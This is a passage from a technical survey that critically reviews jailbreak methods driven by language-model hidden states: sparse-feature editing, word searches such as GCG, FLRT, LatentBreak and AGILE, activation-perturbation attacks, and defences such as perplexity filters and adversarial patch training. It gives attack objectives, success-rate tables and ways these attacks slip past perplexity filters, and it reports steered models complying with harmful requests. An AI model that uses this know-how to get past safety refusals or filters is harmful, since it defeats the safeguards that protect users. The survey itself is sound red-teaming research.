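| lock | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 1.8 |

Top-1 picks "old", while top-10 picks "lock" and may produce "open the lock lock". The sum does not depend on the position, so a token typical of the prompt is picked at every position where it is among the ten candidates. The rule keeps the text on topic but does not make it grammatical, and it probably encourages repetition.

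Shu and colleagues describe the trade-off in similar terms: they find top-1 outputs more literal and fluent, and top-10 outputs closer to the theme of the source. They compare the two variants' success rates in a chart but do not report a fluency score for either, and they do not say which variant produced the main results.

The published outputs are hard to read. Many words appear twice in a row, sometimes with the second copy cut short or misspelled. Scraps of program code, characters from other scripts and raw byte codes appear between them. The prompts are also much longer than the originals, although the rule produces exactly one token per position. Perhaps the procedure keeps many of the original tokens and inserts the new ones next to them. If so, an SFPF prompt is mostly the original prompt with noise added, which would explain why it still contains the request.

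### Results on Qwen3-32B

Shu and colleagues used SFPF to rewrite harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and sent the results to Qwen3-32B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the replies on a scale from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest), and a score below 0.7 counted as a successful attack. They also applied SFPF to the finished prompts of two existing jailbreaks: Adaptive, which wraps the request in a long template of rules, and disguise and reconstruction (DRA), which hides the request in a word puzzle that the target has to solve.

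| Method | ASR | Mean safety score | BLEU with source | Similarity to source | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 0.10 | 0.923 | – | – | 98 |
| SFPF | 0.29 | 0.855 | 0.117 | 0.734 | 163 |
| DRA | 0.73 | 0.307 | 0.000 | 0.071 | 2,048 |
| DRA + SFPF | 0.79 | 0.459 | 0.007 | 0.102 | 3,220 |
| Adaptive | 0.77 | 0.228 | 0.027 | 0.541 | 2,134 |
| Adaptive + SFPF | 0.95 | 0.085 | 0.006 | 0.460 | 3,251 |

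The lengths are probably in characters. SFPF makes prompts between 52% and 66% longer.

Alone, SFPF almost triples the success rate but still fails on most requests. Among the combinations, adding SFPF to Adaptive gives the largest gain, raising the ASR by 18 points and also making the replies less safe on average. Qwen3-32B comes from a different developer than Llama 2, so the finished prompts have some effect beyond the model that SFPF edits. However, the study tests only this pair of models, and inserted noise might transfer just as well as anything specific to the chosen features.

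### How much of the gain is real

With DRA, SFPF raises the ASR from 0.73 to 0.79, but it also raises the mean safety score from 0.307 to 0.459, so the replies are safer on average. Both can rise if more replies fall below the cutoff for a successful attack while the successful ones become milder. Failed attacks score between 0.7 and 1, so the successful ones must have averaged at most 0.16 without SFPF and at least 0.31 with it.

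For SFPF alone, the mean safety score is 0.855 with a spread of 0.319. If the spread is a standard deviation, at most about 22% of the replies can have scored below 0.7, but the reported ASR is 29%. The safety scores and the ASR may come from different sets of replies, or one of the figures may be wrong.

Some of the published successes are also doubtful. In one example with Adaptive, the target only repeated the garbled template, with its blanks unfilled and no instructions. The judge gave this reply 0.0, the worst possible score. In another example, SFPF rewrote a request for help disguising malicious code and lost half of the word that marked the code as malicious. The target asked to see the code, warned against misuse and listed general techniques. This reply scored 0.6, which counted as a success. Two examples cannot show how common such cases are, but they suggest that confused replies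 to garbled prompts may inflate the ASR.

The choice of layer may also have given SFPF an advantage. Shu and colleagues tried many layers and report 29% for the best one, apparently measured on the same requests they used to choose it. They do not say how many requests there were. A fairer comparison would give the original requests as many attempts as SFPF had layers and variants, or use separate requests to choose the layer.

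The preprint does not measure fluency. It uses BLEU to score text quality, but BLEU and the similarity score both measure closeness to the source. A BLEU of 0.117 could come from a fluent paraphrase or from a prompt full of stray fragments. Adding SFPF to Adaptive lowers similarity to the source from 0.541 to 0.460. The preprint also does not measure how much the new prompts differ from each other. Every prompt gets the same edit, so the variety probably comes mostly from the sources and from noise.

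As with NDR, two controls would show what the features contribute. One would raise the same number of random features, and the other would raise none (α = 0). If either control did as well as SFPF, the gain would come from garbling the prompt.

### How reliable sparse features are

SFPF's weaknesses do not rule out better methods that edit sparse features. Research results from 2026 are mixed on how well such features work.

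Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features by building artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. Yet three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A low reconstruction loss, which Shu and colleagues use to check their SAEs, is therefore weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

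On real hidden states, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted SAEs did about as well at changing one fact in a model's answers while leaving related facts alone (0.73, against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs). The team presents this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment on SAEs themselves.

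Jørgensen and Hansen report better results with SAE features. They selected features using labelled data and a check of each feature's effect on the output, and they tuned the steering strength for each one. On AxBench, a benchmark that scores whether steered text includes a concept, follows instructions and stays fluent, their features came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. This suggests that poor feature selection explains part of the earlier disappointing results with SAEs, and that SFPF, which uses simple averaging, might have done better with a more careful selection method.

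Even a well-chosen feature can behave unexpectedly as its strength changes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature for coffee and health that works at a factor of 5, gives odd results at 6 and breaks the output at 8. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a feature that seemed to represent a model's disclaimers about being an AI. At a higher strength, the model stopped giving the disclaimers and wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead.

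Their experiments on several features at once are closer to SFPF. Suppressing any one of three features left unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe, intact. Suppressing all three together turned the answers into sentence skeletons full of placeholders. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 such answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the team disturbed the hidden states just as strongly in random directions. The damage therefore came from the particular combination of features, not just the size of the edit. SFPF raises features instead of suppressing them, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that features can have joint effects that don't appear when each is tested alone.

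Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that common checks for broken text, which look for loops and very short outputs, detected no problems in some settings where word variety had fallen to a third of normal.

### Predicting side effects before an edit

Testing every feature at every strength takes a lot of compute, so two studies examine how much one can predict from the SAE itself. Khan and colleagues looked for the smallest strength at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features whose directions were close to those of many other features tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was as strong as −0.546 in one model, but only between −0.16 and −0.27 in another. A plausible reason for the pattern is that pushing along one feature's direction also activates neighboring features, which add to the effect if theirs is similar.

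In one of Khan and colleagues' settings, the features that worked at all needed strengths that varied by a factor of five. SFPF's single α is therefore probably too weak for some selected features and too strong for others. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, and at one layer they excluded about 24% of the outputs as degenerate.

Duan (2026) measured the side effects of steering 300 features in each of four models in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. The paper uses two measures. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the next-token scores in the same direction across different texts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the edit's effect on the next-token scores. Duan predicted both from properties such as how crowded a feature's direction is, how often the feature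 is active together with others, and how directly it affects the output.

The predictions beat simple baselines in all four models. Duan then used the predictions to choose new features expected to be clean or messy, and steered with both groups on new texts.

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.486 / 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 (not significant) |
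| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Screening helped on both measures only in GPT-2-small, the oldest of the four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered collateral by about a quarter but had no clear effect on stability. The most useful predictor differed between models, so a team would have to measure some side effects in its own model before predicting the rest.

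The collateral score counts changes in hidden features, which may not be visible in the text. Duan also edited one feature at a time and used a single strength in most experiments. These predictions could help remove the features with the most side effects from a mask like SFPF's, but neither study tests whether the predictions hold when a method raises hundreds of features together.

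## Choosing words by their effect on hidden states

SFPF edits a hidden state and then converts it back into words, and its prompts become hard to read during that conversion. A search over wordings instead starts from readable text, tries small changes to the words, and uses hidden states only to decide which changes to keep, so every prompt it scores is real text.

### Scoring words by distance

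Suppose the aim is to reword "Get me a soup recipe" so that a model represents it more like a polite request. Hidden states again have two dimensions. The average over a set of polite requests is µ = (4, 2), and the original sentence has the hidden state (1, −2), which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 away. The search tries other words in the first position:

| Candidate | Hidden state | Distance to µ | Same request? |
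|---|---|---|---|
| Get me a soup recipe | (1, −2) | 5.0 | – |
| Bring me a soup recipe | (0, −2) | 5.7 | Yes |
| Find me a soup recipe | (1, −1) | 4.2 | Yes |
| Give me a soup recipe | (2, −1) | 3.6 | Yes |
| Sell me a soup recipe | (3, 1) | 1.4 | No |

"Sell" comes closest but changes the request, so the search rejects it and keeps "Give". The search then tries replacements for the other words and repeats the process until no replacement brings the sentence's hidden state closer to (4, 2). Synonyms may not move it all the way there. An additive edit with v = (3, 4) would reach (4, 2) in one step, but it would not produce a sentence.

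### Penalizing unnatural text

Earlier searches had few limits on the words they could use. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known method from 2023, adds a string of tokens to a request and swaps them one at a time to make the target more likely to begin its reply with an agreeing phrase. The strings are usually gibberish. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, list a perplexity above 100,000 for GCG's prompts against Llama-2-7B. They tried to get readable attacks by adding penalties to what the search minimizes:

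loss = A + c × S + r × R

The term A measures how differently the target behaves from a copy that the team fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. One version of A is the squared distance between the target's hidden states and the copy's, averaged over the tokens of a harmful reply. Another compares their next-token probabilities. S is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity, R measures repetition, and c and r are weights.

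The weights determine which prompt the search selects. Suppose one prompt has A = 1 and a perplexity of 1,000, another has A = 1.5 and a perplexity of 30, and neither contains repetition. With c = 0.1, the totals are 1.69 and 1.84, so the search selects the garbled prompt, which has the lower total. Raising c to 0.2 changes the totals to 2.38 and 2.18, so the search selects the readable one.

A perplexity penalty alone did not produce readable text. The search found strings that repeated the same tokens many times, or that made no sense to a person but had high probability under the target model. One such attack had a perplexity of only 17.6. Thompson and Sklar therefore averaged S over several models, since two or three models are less likely to all assign high probability to the same nonsense. To reduce repetition, they added R, which sums (n − 1)^1.5 over the distinct tokens, where n is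 the number of times each token occurs, and divides the total by the prompt's length. Before that division, a token that appears twice adds 1 and one that appears five times adds 8. They acknowledge that R penalizes words like "the" too heavily.

On the 520 requests in AdvBench, they report these results:

| Target | ASR | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.4% | 12.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 96.0% | 32.9 |
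| Llama-3-8B | 93.5% | 32.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 95.4% | 287.4 |

Thompson and Sklar report a success rate above 93% at a perplexity below 33 on three models, which was a strong result for 2024. These runs compared output probabilities rather than hidden states, so they are not evidence that hidden states are a useful guide for choosing words. Thompson and Sklar used the hidden-state version for some of their published examples but give no success rate for it. The low perplexity is not evidence that the prompts are readable either, because the runs left out the repetition penalty and measured perplexity only with the target model, and Thompson and Sklar note that the attacks often repeat tokens.

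They did use the full set of penalties to find a single piece of text meant to work when placed around any request. The text had a perplexity of 106 to 124 and succeeded on 88–90% of new requests against the three models they had optimized it for. Its success rate was lower on other models: 69% on GPT-3.5-turbo, 12–15% on three versions of GPT-4, and 3% on Llama-3-8B.

### LatentBreak: synonyms only

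LatentBreak, the October 2025 method of Mura and colleagues, has no perplexity penalty. It limits the search to words that should fit the sentence anyway. For each word in a refused request, GPT-4o-mini suggests up to 20 replacements that suit the grammar and the meaning. LatentBreak measures how far each reworded prompt's hidden state is from µ, the average for 128 harmless instructions, and keeps a replacement if

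‖h(new prompt) − µ‖ < the smallest distance so far

and GPT-4o-mini, in a separate role, finds that the core intent is the same as in the original request. After each pass through the sentence, the target answers the current prompt. The search ends when a judge marks the reply as a success, or after 30 passes.

The judge compares the reply with the original request, a safeguard that NDR's evaluation lacked. The intent check is lenient because its instructions require it to accept any prompt that would arguably lead to a similar outcome. In one published success, a request about forging an opioid prescription became one about composing a prescribing document, and the printed part of the reply lists what an ordinary prescription contains.

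The team tested LatentBreak on 13 open models with 159 requests from HarmBench. The table shows results for seven of the models, with and without a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that look unnatural. The rival is whichever of four other white-box attacks did best without the filter.

| Target | Unedited requests | LatentBreak | LatentBreak, filtered | Best rival | Best rival, filtered |
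|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 43.4% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0% | 75.5% | 71.1% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 8.8% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 28.3% | 23.9% | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 8.2% | 57.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.6% | 10.7% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-RR | 0.0% | 23.9% | 18.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

Without the filter, at least one rival beats LatentBreak on eight of the 13 models. LatentBreak leads on the other five: Qwen-7B, gpt-oss-20B, and three models with extra training against attacks, including Mistral-7B-RR. With the filter, it leads on all 13. Some of its gain over the unedited requests may come from extra attempts, since it can collect up to 30 replies per request. Two of the figures are uncertain, because an appendix that repeats the evaluation with three random seeds gives 19.5% for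 Llama-3-8B instead of 28.3%, and 49.1% for Phi-3-mini instead of 61.6%.

### What a perplexity filter catches

The simplest filter rejects any prompt whose overall perplexity is above a cutoff. This catches GCG, but a long, fluent template can hide a garbled part. If 480 tokens have a perplexity of 10 and another 20 have a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 13.

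Mura and colleagues therefore slide a window of ten tokens along the prompt and use the highest perplexity of any window. For a request to explain that cigarettes are healthy, this value is 85. It rises to 127 after LatentBreak replaces one word, to 968 when another language model rewrites the request at length, and to over 323,000 when GCG adds its string. The team set the cutoff so that the filter wrongly rejects three of 600 harmless prompts (0.5%), which means a few unusual prompts largely determine the cutoff.

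LatentBreak's advantage depends on the type of filter. When the filter used the average perplexity of the whole prompt, computed by each target model, the two attacks with long templates succeeded as often as before, but LatentBreak's success rate fell from 54.7% to 28.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 59.8% to 0.0% on Gemma-7B. A short prompt has few other tokens to offset the high perplexity of an odd word. But on Gemma, the filter also blocked all the unedited requests that had worked without it, so it probably rejects short requests in general.

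The results also depend on which model computes the perplexity. The team tried 13 and used the one that caught the rival attacks best. AutoDAN, one of those rivals, evolves long role-play templates by swapping words and sentences. Its average success rate was only about 29% with no filter. After filtering, it fell to 0.0% with the chosen model but stayed between 22% and 29% with 11 of the other 12. LatentBreak's average stayed between 37% and 42% with all 13. LatentBreak therefore seems to resist the window filter regardless of which of these models is used, but AutoDAN's drop to 0.0% depends heavily on the choice of model.

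Researchers do not agree on a cutoff either. *One Leak Away* (2025) treats prompts with a perplexity below 150 as natural, while *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* uses a cutoff of 400. A perplexity filter takes little compute and can block gibberish, but it can't stop a harmful request in ordinary English, because perplexity does not measure whether a request is harmful. It may also reject real users' prompts more often than these tests suggest, since clean instruction sets contain little slang and few typing errors.

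### Whether hidden states are a good guide

To find out how much the hidden states contribute, Mura and colleagues built a variant called LogitBreak. It uses the same suggested words and intent check, but selects words that make the target more likely to start its reply with an agreeing phrase.

| Target | Unedited requests | LogitBreak | LatentBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6% | 8% | 54% |
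| Phi-3-mini | 0% | 10% | 54% |
| Vicuna-13B | 24% | 30% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 14% | 24% | 58% |
| Qwen-7B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The comparison with LogitBreak is the kind of control that NDR and SFPF lacked, and it is good evidence that the hidden states matter. It slightly favors LatentBreak, because the team picked the layer for each model by its success on 50 AdvBench requests, apparently the same ones as in this test, while LogitBreak has no layer to choose. Still, that advantage alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 30 points or more on five models.

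Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, found a smaller benefit with a different attack, AutoDAN. They changed only how it scores its candidates. Ordinary AutoDAN runs the whole target model to measure how likely an agreeing reply is. Their version runs only the earlier layers and gives the hidden state to a probe, a small classifier that estimates the chance of a refusal. Only the best candidates then go through the whole model. This cut the time per search round by up to 72%, with success rates the team calls competitive with ordinary AutoDAN's. On models with three and four billion parameters, the search often did equally well with either score. The probe was more useful on a model with 27 billion.

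The two results may differ because AutoDAN starts from a template that already works fairly well, while LatentBreak starts from a plain request. Changing one word of a plain request may hardly affect the chance that the model agrees to it, which would leave LogitBreak with little information for choosing words.

The two methods' hidden-state scores also measure different things. LatentBreak's µ reflects everything typical of its 128 harmless instructions, including style and length, so a prompt can get closer to µ just by sounding more like them. To keep their probe from relying on style, Collu and colleagues had a language model rewrite refusable requests in the style of harmless ones and vice versa. LatentBreak might benefit from a similar step.

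### AGILE: rewriting before editing

AGILE, introduced in *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (August 2025), changes the text much more. First, a language model generates a conversation with an unusual theme or style and rewrites the request to fit it, making it longer and more elaborate. This stage uses no hidden states. AGILE then makes small edits guided by two classifiers applied to the target's hidden state at the end of the prompt. One predicts refusals with about 90% accuracy and helps choose synonyms for influential words. The other separates malicious from benign requests with about 99% accuracy and helps choose extra words, which are inserted where they should affect the meaning least.

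For each synonym, AGILE computes

loss = log(1 + exp(z_refuse − z_comply)),

where the two z values are the classifier's scores for refusing and complying. If the refusal score is higher by 2, the loss is 2.13. It falls to 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the refusal score is lower by 2. AGILE can therefore tell which of two wordings is closer to working, even if the target would refuse both.

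To preserve meaning, AGILE requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between the sentence embeddings of the original and rewritten requests, and at least 0.9 for the later edits. The second limit seems to be measured against the rewritten request. If so, the two changes can add up. Similarities of 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to angles of 53° and 26°, so the final prompt could be up to 79° from the original, a similarity of 0.19, though few prompts are likely to drift that far.

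On 200 HarmBench requests, AGILE had success rates of 68.5% to 89.0% against six open models with three to nine billion parameters. It had the highest rate on five models and was second to AutoDAN on Llama-3.1-8B. A request counted as a success if at least one of its 25 prompts got a reply with the highest harmfulness rating. Figures in the appendix imply that a single prompt succeeded only about 10% to 28% of the time, depending on the model.

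The edits guided by hidden states account for little of this. When the team added the parts of AGILE one at a time, the rewriting stage brought the largest gain and the guided edits brought a smaller one. Success rates generally fell with nine positions to edit instead of five, and one reply about theft turned into a whimsical story with little harmful content.

AGILE's prompts transfer well. The team optimized them on Llama-3-8B and sent them to twelve other models. On the eight open models, AGILE's prompts beat the transferred prompts of every rival, and the loss compared with attacking a model directly was at most eight points where the team measured it. Results were more mixed on the closed models, where AGILE beat every rival on two but not on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rewriting stage, which does not depend on the target model, could explain most of this transfer, rather than the use of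 hidden states. Sending the rewritten requests to the same models without the guided edits would show whether it does.

A perplexity filter lowered AGILE's success rate only slightly, from 77% to 74% on Llama-2-7B and from 76% to 73% on Llama-3-8B. The filter averaged perplexity over the whole prompt, which makes long prompts more likely to pass. A sliding window might catch more attacks, because the inserted words are sampled at random from the vocabulary and may not fit their surroundings. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, lowered the rates more, to 60% and 59%.

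### How far a change of words can go

A language model usually suggests synonyms that fit the surrounding words, so each replacement should keep the text fairly fluent. An edit to the hidden states of the model writing the text has no such safeguard. But many synonym replacements together can still make a prompt clumsy. One of LatentBreak's prompts begins "Present how aiming to", and another asks for a "thoroughly described systematic course". Neither the LatentBreak paper nor the AGILE paper reports an average perplexity for its prompts.

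A drawback of small changes is that they may not move the hidden state far. Mura and colleagues plotted the hidden states of successful prompts for two models. Other attacks moved the hidden states into tight clusters near those of harmless requests, while LatentBreak left them close to where they started. If this preliminary analysis is right, a prompt can succeed without reaching the harmless region, and distance to µ is useful for comparing synonyms but does not explain why the target complies.

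A search over arbitrary tokens can come closer to the effect of a direct edit than a search over synonyms, but it doesn't always match it. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, Akar (2026) recorded the hidden states that a steering vector produces, then searched for a string of arbitrary tokens that produces nearly the same states without any edit. For a vector that makes a model answer in German, such strings reproduced the effect almost perfectly. With strings found for a vector that steers away from refusing, the model often avoided stock refusal phrases, but a stricter classifier found that it complied much less often. Either no string of tokens has the full effect, or the search failed to find one. A search limited to synonyms has far fewer options, so it probably reproduces even less of a direct edit's effect.

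Small changes probably also limit variety, though neither LatentBreak nor AGILE measures how much the new prompts differ from each other. LatentBreak stops at the first success and returns one prompt per request. On most models, that prompt is only 6% to 33% longer than the original. Repeated runs on the same request would tend to find the same few synonyms. AGILE's 25 prompts per request should vary more, but that variety would come from the invented conversations rather than the hidden states. STAR's steering vectors, by contrast, change the whole strategy of an attack.

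A word-level search therefore suits a team that already knows which requests to test and wants to find out whether a refusal depends on the exact wording. Mura and colleagues have not tested whether LatentBreak's prompts work on models other than the one they were optimized for.

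## Editing the model under test, and training on the failures found

Every method so far produces a prompt that someone could type. When a team edits the target model instead, the prompt stays the same. The test case is then a pair (x, δ), where x is the prompt and the perturbation δ is a vector the team adds to the hidden states at some layer. The test case succeeds if the target answers x safely without δ and unsafely with it.

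Because the prompt does not change, it keeps its intent and stays as readable as it was. Any damage appears in the reply instead.

### From a refusal vector to unlabelled search

The idea of editing the model under test dates from 2023. An early experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat computed the difference between the mean hidden states for answers that refuse and answers that comply, then subtracted this refusal vector while the model replied. The edited model's replies included opinions it would normally decline to give and a claim that it loved eating cereal. The reasoning was that editing hidden states is quicker than searching through inputs, and that if a small edit brings out a behaviour, some unusual input may do so too. Finding no such edit would also be better evidence of safety than a list of prompts that failed to bring out the behaviour.

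Wang and Shu built on this approach to attack models on truthfulness, toxicity, bias and refusal. A version of the target model without safety training generates the bad answers, and the steering vector is the average difference between the two models' hidden states on the same prompts. They choose a steering strength that balances the attack's effect against the output's perplexity.

Both methods require the team to know which behaviour it is looking for. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) removes this requirement. Its method, often called MELBO, looks for a vector v of fixed length R that changes a later layer as much as possible when added at an early one. In simplified form, it solves

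maximize ‖h_late(v) − h_late(0)‖, subject to ‖v‖ = R.

In one test, the method learned 32 mutually perpendicular vectors from a single dangerous request to Qwen-14B-Chat. Most of them only reworded the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as part of a fantasy game, and two made it actually comply. Random vectors of the same length usually only rephrased the ordinary reply, which suggests that the direction of the learned vectors mattered, not just their length.

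### Measuring how easily a safe reply gives way

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, found that random directions can be enough. Their activation steering attack draws a random vector δ and rescales it to match the hidden state h:

δ' = mean(h) + SD(h) × (δ − mean(δ)) / SD(δ)

Each mean and standard deviation is computed over the coordinates of a single vector. Suppose h = (3, −1, 3, −1), with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the random draw is δ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Then δ' = (3, 3, −1, −1), and the target continues from h + δ' = (6, 2, 2, −2). The attack repeats the edit before every new token.

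The perturbation δ' has the same mean and standard deviation as h, so it is always exactly as long as h, although Gu and colleagues describe such perturbations as small. In a space with thousands of dimensions, if the mean is near zero, adding δ' turns h by about 45° and lengthens it by about 40%. This may explain why random vectors had little effect in the MELBO experiments but a large effect here.

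To measure the effect, the team tracks the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the target's original reply, which is the sum of its tokens' negative log-probabilities (perplexity uses their average). If a refusal has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the NLL is 1.05. If a perturbation lowers each probability to 0.5, the NLL rises to 6.93. The team doesn't need to invent a harmful reply to aim for, and can use the measure in the same way for every request and model. Perturbations raised the NLL of safe replies in the team's tests. A higher NLL means that the original reply has become less likely, but the model may now favor a differently worded refusal or nonsense rather than an unsafe reply.

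A second version of the attack replaces the random vector with a gradient. It takes a response opening that agrees to the request, computes how the loss on that opening changes with the hidden state, and keeps only the sign of each coordinate before rescaling. The printed formula adds the result to the hidden state, which should raise the loss and make the agreeing opening less likely. The plus sign may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the attack must work for a reason other than the one given.

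### What the attack found across models and layers

The team applied the random attack to 100 AdvBench requests at every layer of 12 open models, for a total of 43,200 trials. They reported the success rate at the best single layer and the share of requests for which the attack worked at one or more layers. They then ran the gradient version on four of the models.

| Target | Random, best layer | Random, any layer | Gradient, best layer | Gradient, any layer |
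|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 55% | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 89% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 69% | 99% | 64% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 96% | 82% | 99% |

Without perturbation, the instruction-tuned models had very low attack success rates. With perturbation, their rates rose much closer to those of the base models, which have had no safety training. Gu and colleagues conclude that safety training changes a model's outputs without making its internal states robust.

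The "any layer" figures look more alarming than they should because a model with 32 layers gives the attack 32 attempts at each request, each with a chance of a false positive. In a separate check, the judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on only 79% of replies, though the team does not report how many of the errors were false positives. The best-layer figures are less affected by this problem, but they vary with the random seed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best-layer rate was 42%, 56% and 65% with three different seeds.

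Successes clustered at certain layers, which the team calls fragile, and the same requests tended to succeed at several layers. The team collected 4,862 successes from eight of the models into a benchmark, ASABench, after a further check that the original reply was safe and the perturbed one was not. The eight models have 296 layers in total, and the 100 requests were tried at each layer, so about one trial in six passed. Although the benchmark is large, its prompts vary little because all its cases come from at most 100 requests.

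Gu and colleagues also combined the random attack with GCG, which searches for adversarial strings. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GCG alone worked on 14% of requests and the combination worked on 93%. The random attack alone reached 96%, though with different settings, so GCG may have contributed little.

### Layer-wise adversarial patch training

The probe also provides a training method. Where the attack raises the NLL of the safe reply, layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT) adjusts the model's weights to lower it again while random noise disturbs a fragile layer. Training takes only 20 steps. To limit side effects, the team then averages the new weights with the old ones:

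θ_final = λθ_trained + (1 − λ)θ_original

It uses the largest λ, up to 0.5, that keeps accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within five points of the original. The next table compares each model before and after LAPT on the held-out part of ASABench, GSM8K (school math problems), and CommonsenseQA.

| Target | ASR at the most fragile layer | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
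| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 33% → 20% | 39% → 34% | 36% → 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 44% → 25% | 65% → 62% | 78% → 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 40% → 20% | 41% → 50% | 68% → 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

LAPT lowers the attack success rate on every model, most of all on two instruction-tuned ones. The losses on CommonsenseQA are small partly because of how the team chose λ. GSM8K is a fairer test of general ability, and accuracy on it fell by one to five points on five models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved least, probably because its λ could be no higher than 0.1, which keeps only a tenth of the change in its weights.

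Results were just as uneven on HEx-PHI, another benchmark of harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 62.75% to 15.71% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct but only from 37.09% to 33.37% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Two more comparisons would make these results easier to interpret. Training the models on the same safe replies without noise would show whether extra practice at refusing accounts for part of the gain. Counting refusals of harmless requests would show whether the models became more robust simply by refusing more often. GSM8K and CommonsenseQA can't show this because they contain no borderline requests.

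### Steering that was not meant to affect safety

Developers use steering vectors to change a model's tone, personality or output format, and these edits can also change how it responds to harmful requests.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audits steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each vector is the difference between a model's hidden states for two answers to the same multiple-choice question, one that shows the trait and one that does not, averaged over questions. The audit uses 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, both unmodified and inside two simple jailbreak templates. One forbids apologies and refusals, and the other requires the reply to begin with a given sentence.

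On plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The 57-point rise and 50-point fall mentioned earlier both occurred when steering was combined with a template. In one example with Qwen-14B, the rate was 4% without steering, 42% with the self-awareness vector and 80% with the vector and a template. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised the rate, while a vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it.

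The audit tests whether overlap with refusal explains these changes by measuring each steering vector's cosine similarity with a refusal direction, which is the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, vectors that pointed more towards refusal lowered the success rate more, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The fitted line was steepest for the largest model, Qwen-32B, where a 0.1 increase in cosine similarity was associated with an additional drop in success rate of about 19 points per unit of steering strength. The smallest model, Qwen-3B, showed no such relationship.

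Correlations this strong might suggest that removing the overlap would solve the problem. The audit tested this by subtracting from each vector v its component along the refusal direction r, a vector of length 1:

v⊥ = v − (v · r) r

For the five larger models, this subtraction reduced the average change in success rate by only 15% to 25%. The audit gives two possible reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, and later layers may rebuild the subtracted component. The correlations are also based on few vectors, about nine per model judging by the reported p-value. Overlap with refusal is still a good warning sign, although removing it doesn't adequately fix the problem.

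Ordinary users also experience the side effects. In the Qwen models, a vector that pointed towards refusal made the model refuse harmless requests more often, and a vector that pointed away from refusal made it refuse them less often.

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two vectors that a developer might well deploy. One makes a model more willing to answer. It was built from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying opening. The other makes the model write in JSON, a format for structured data. Both worked. On Gemma-7B, for example, the first lowered refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

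The vectors also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests. On 400 HarmBench requests with no jailbreak, the compliance vector raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised it on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. Automated jailbreaks also succeeded more often. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate of one that combines several persuasion techniques rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to 88.75% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also improved, but on samples of only 50 requests. The attacker in these tests sends ordinary text and has no control over the vector.

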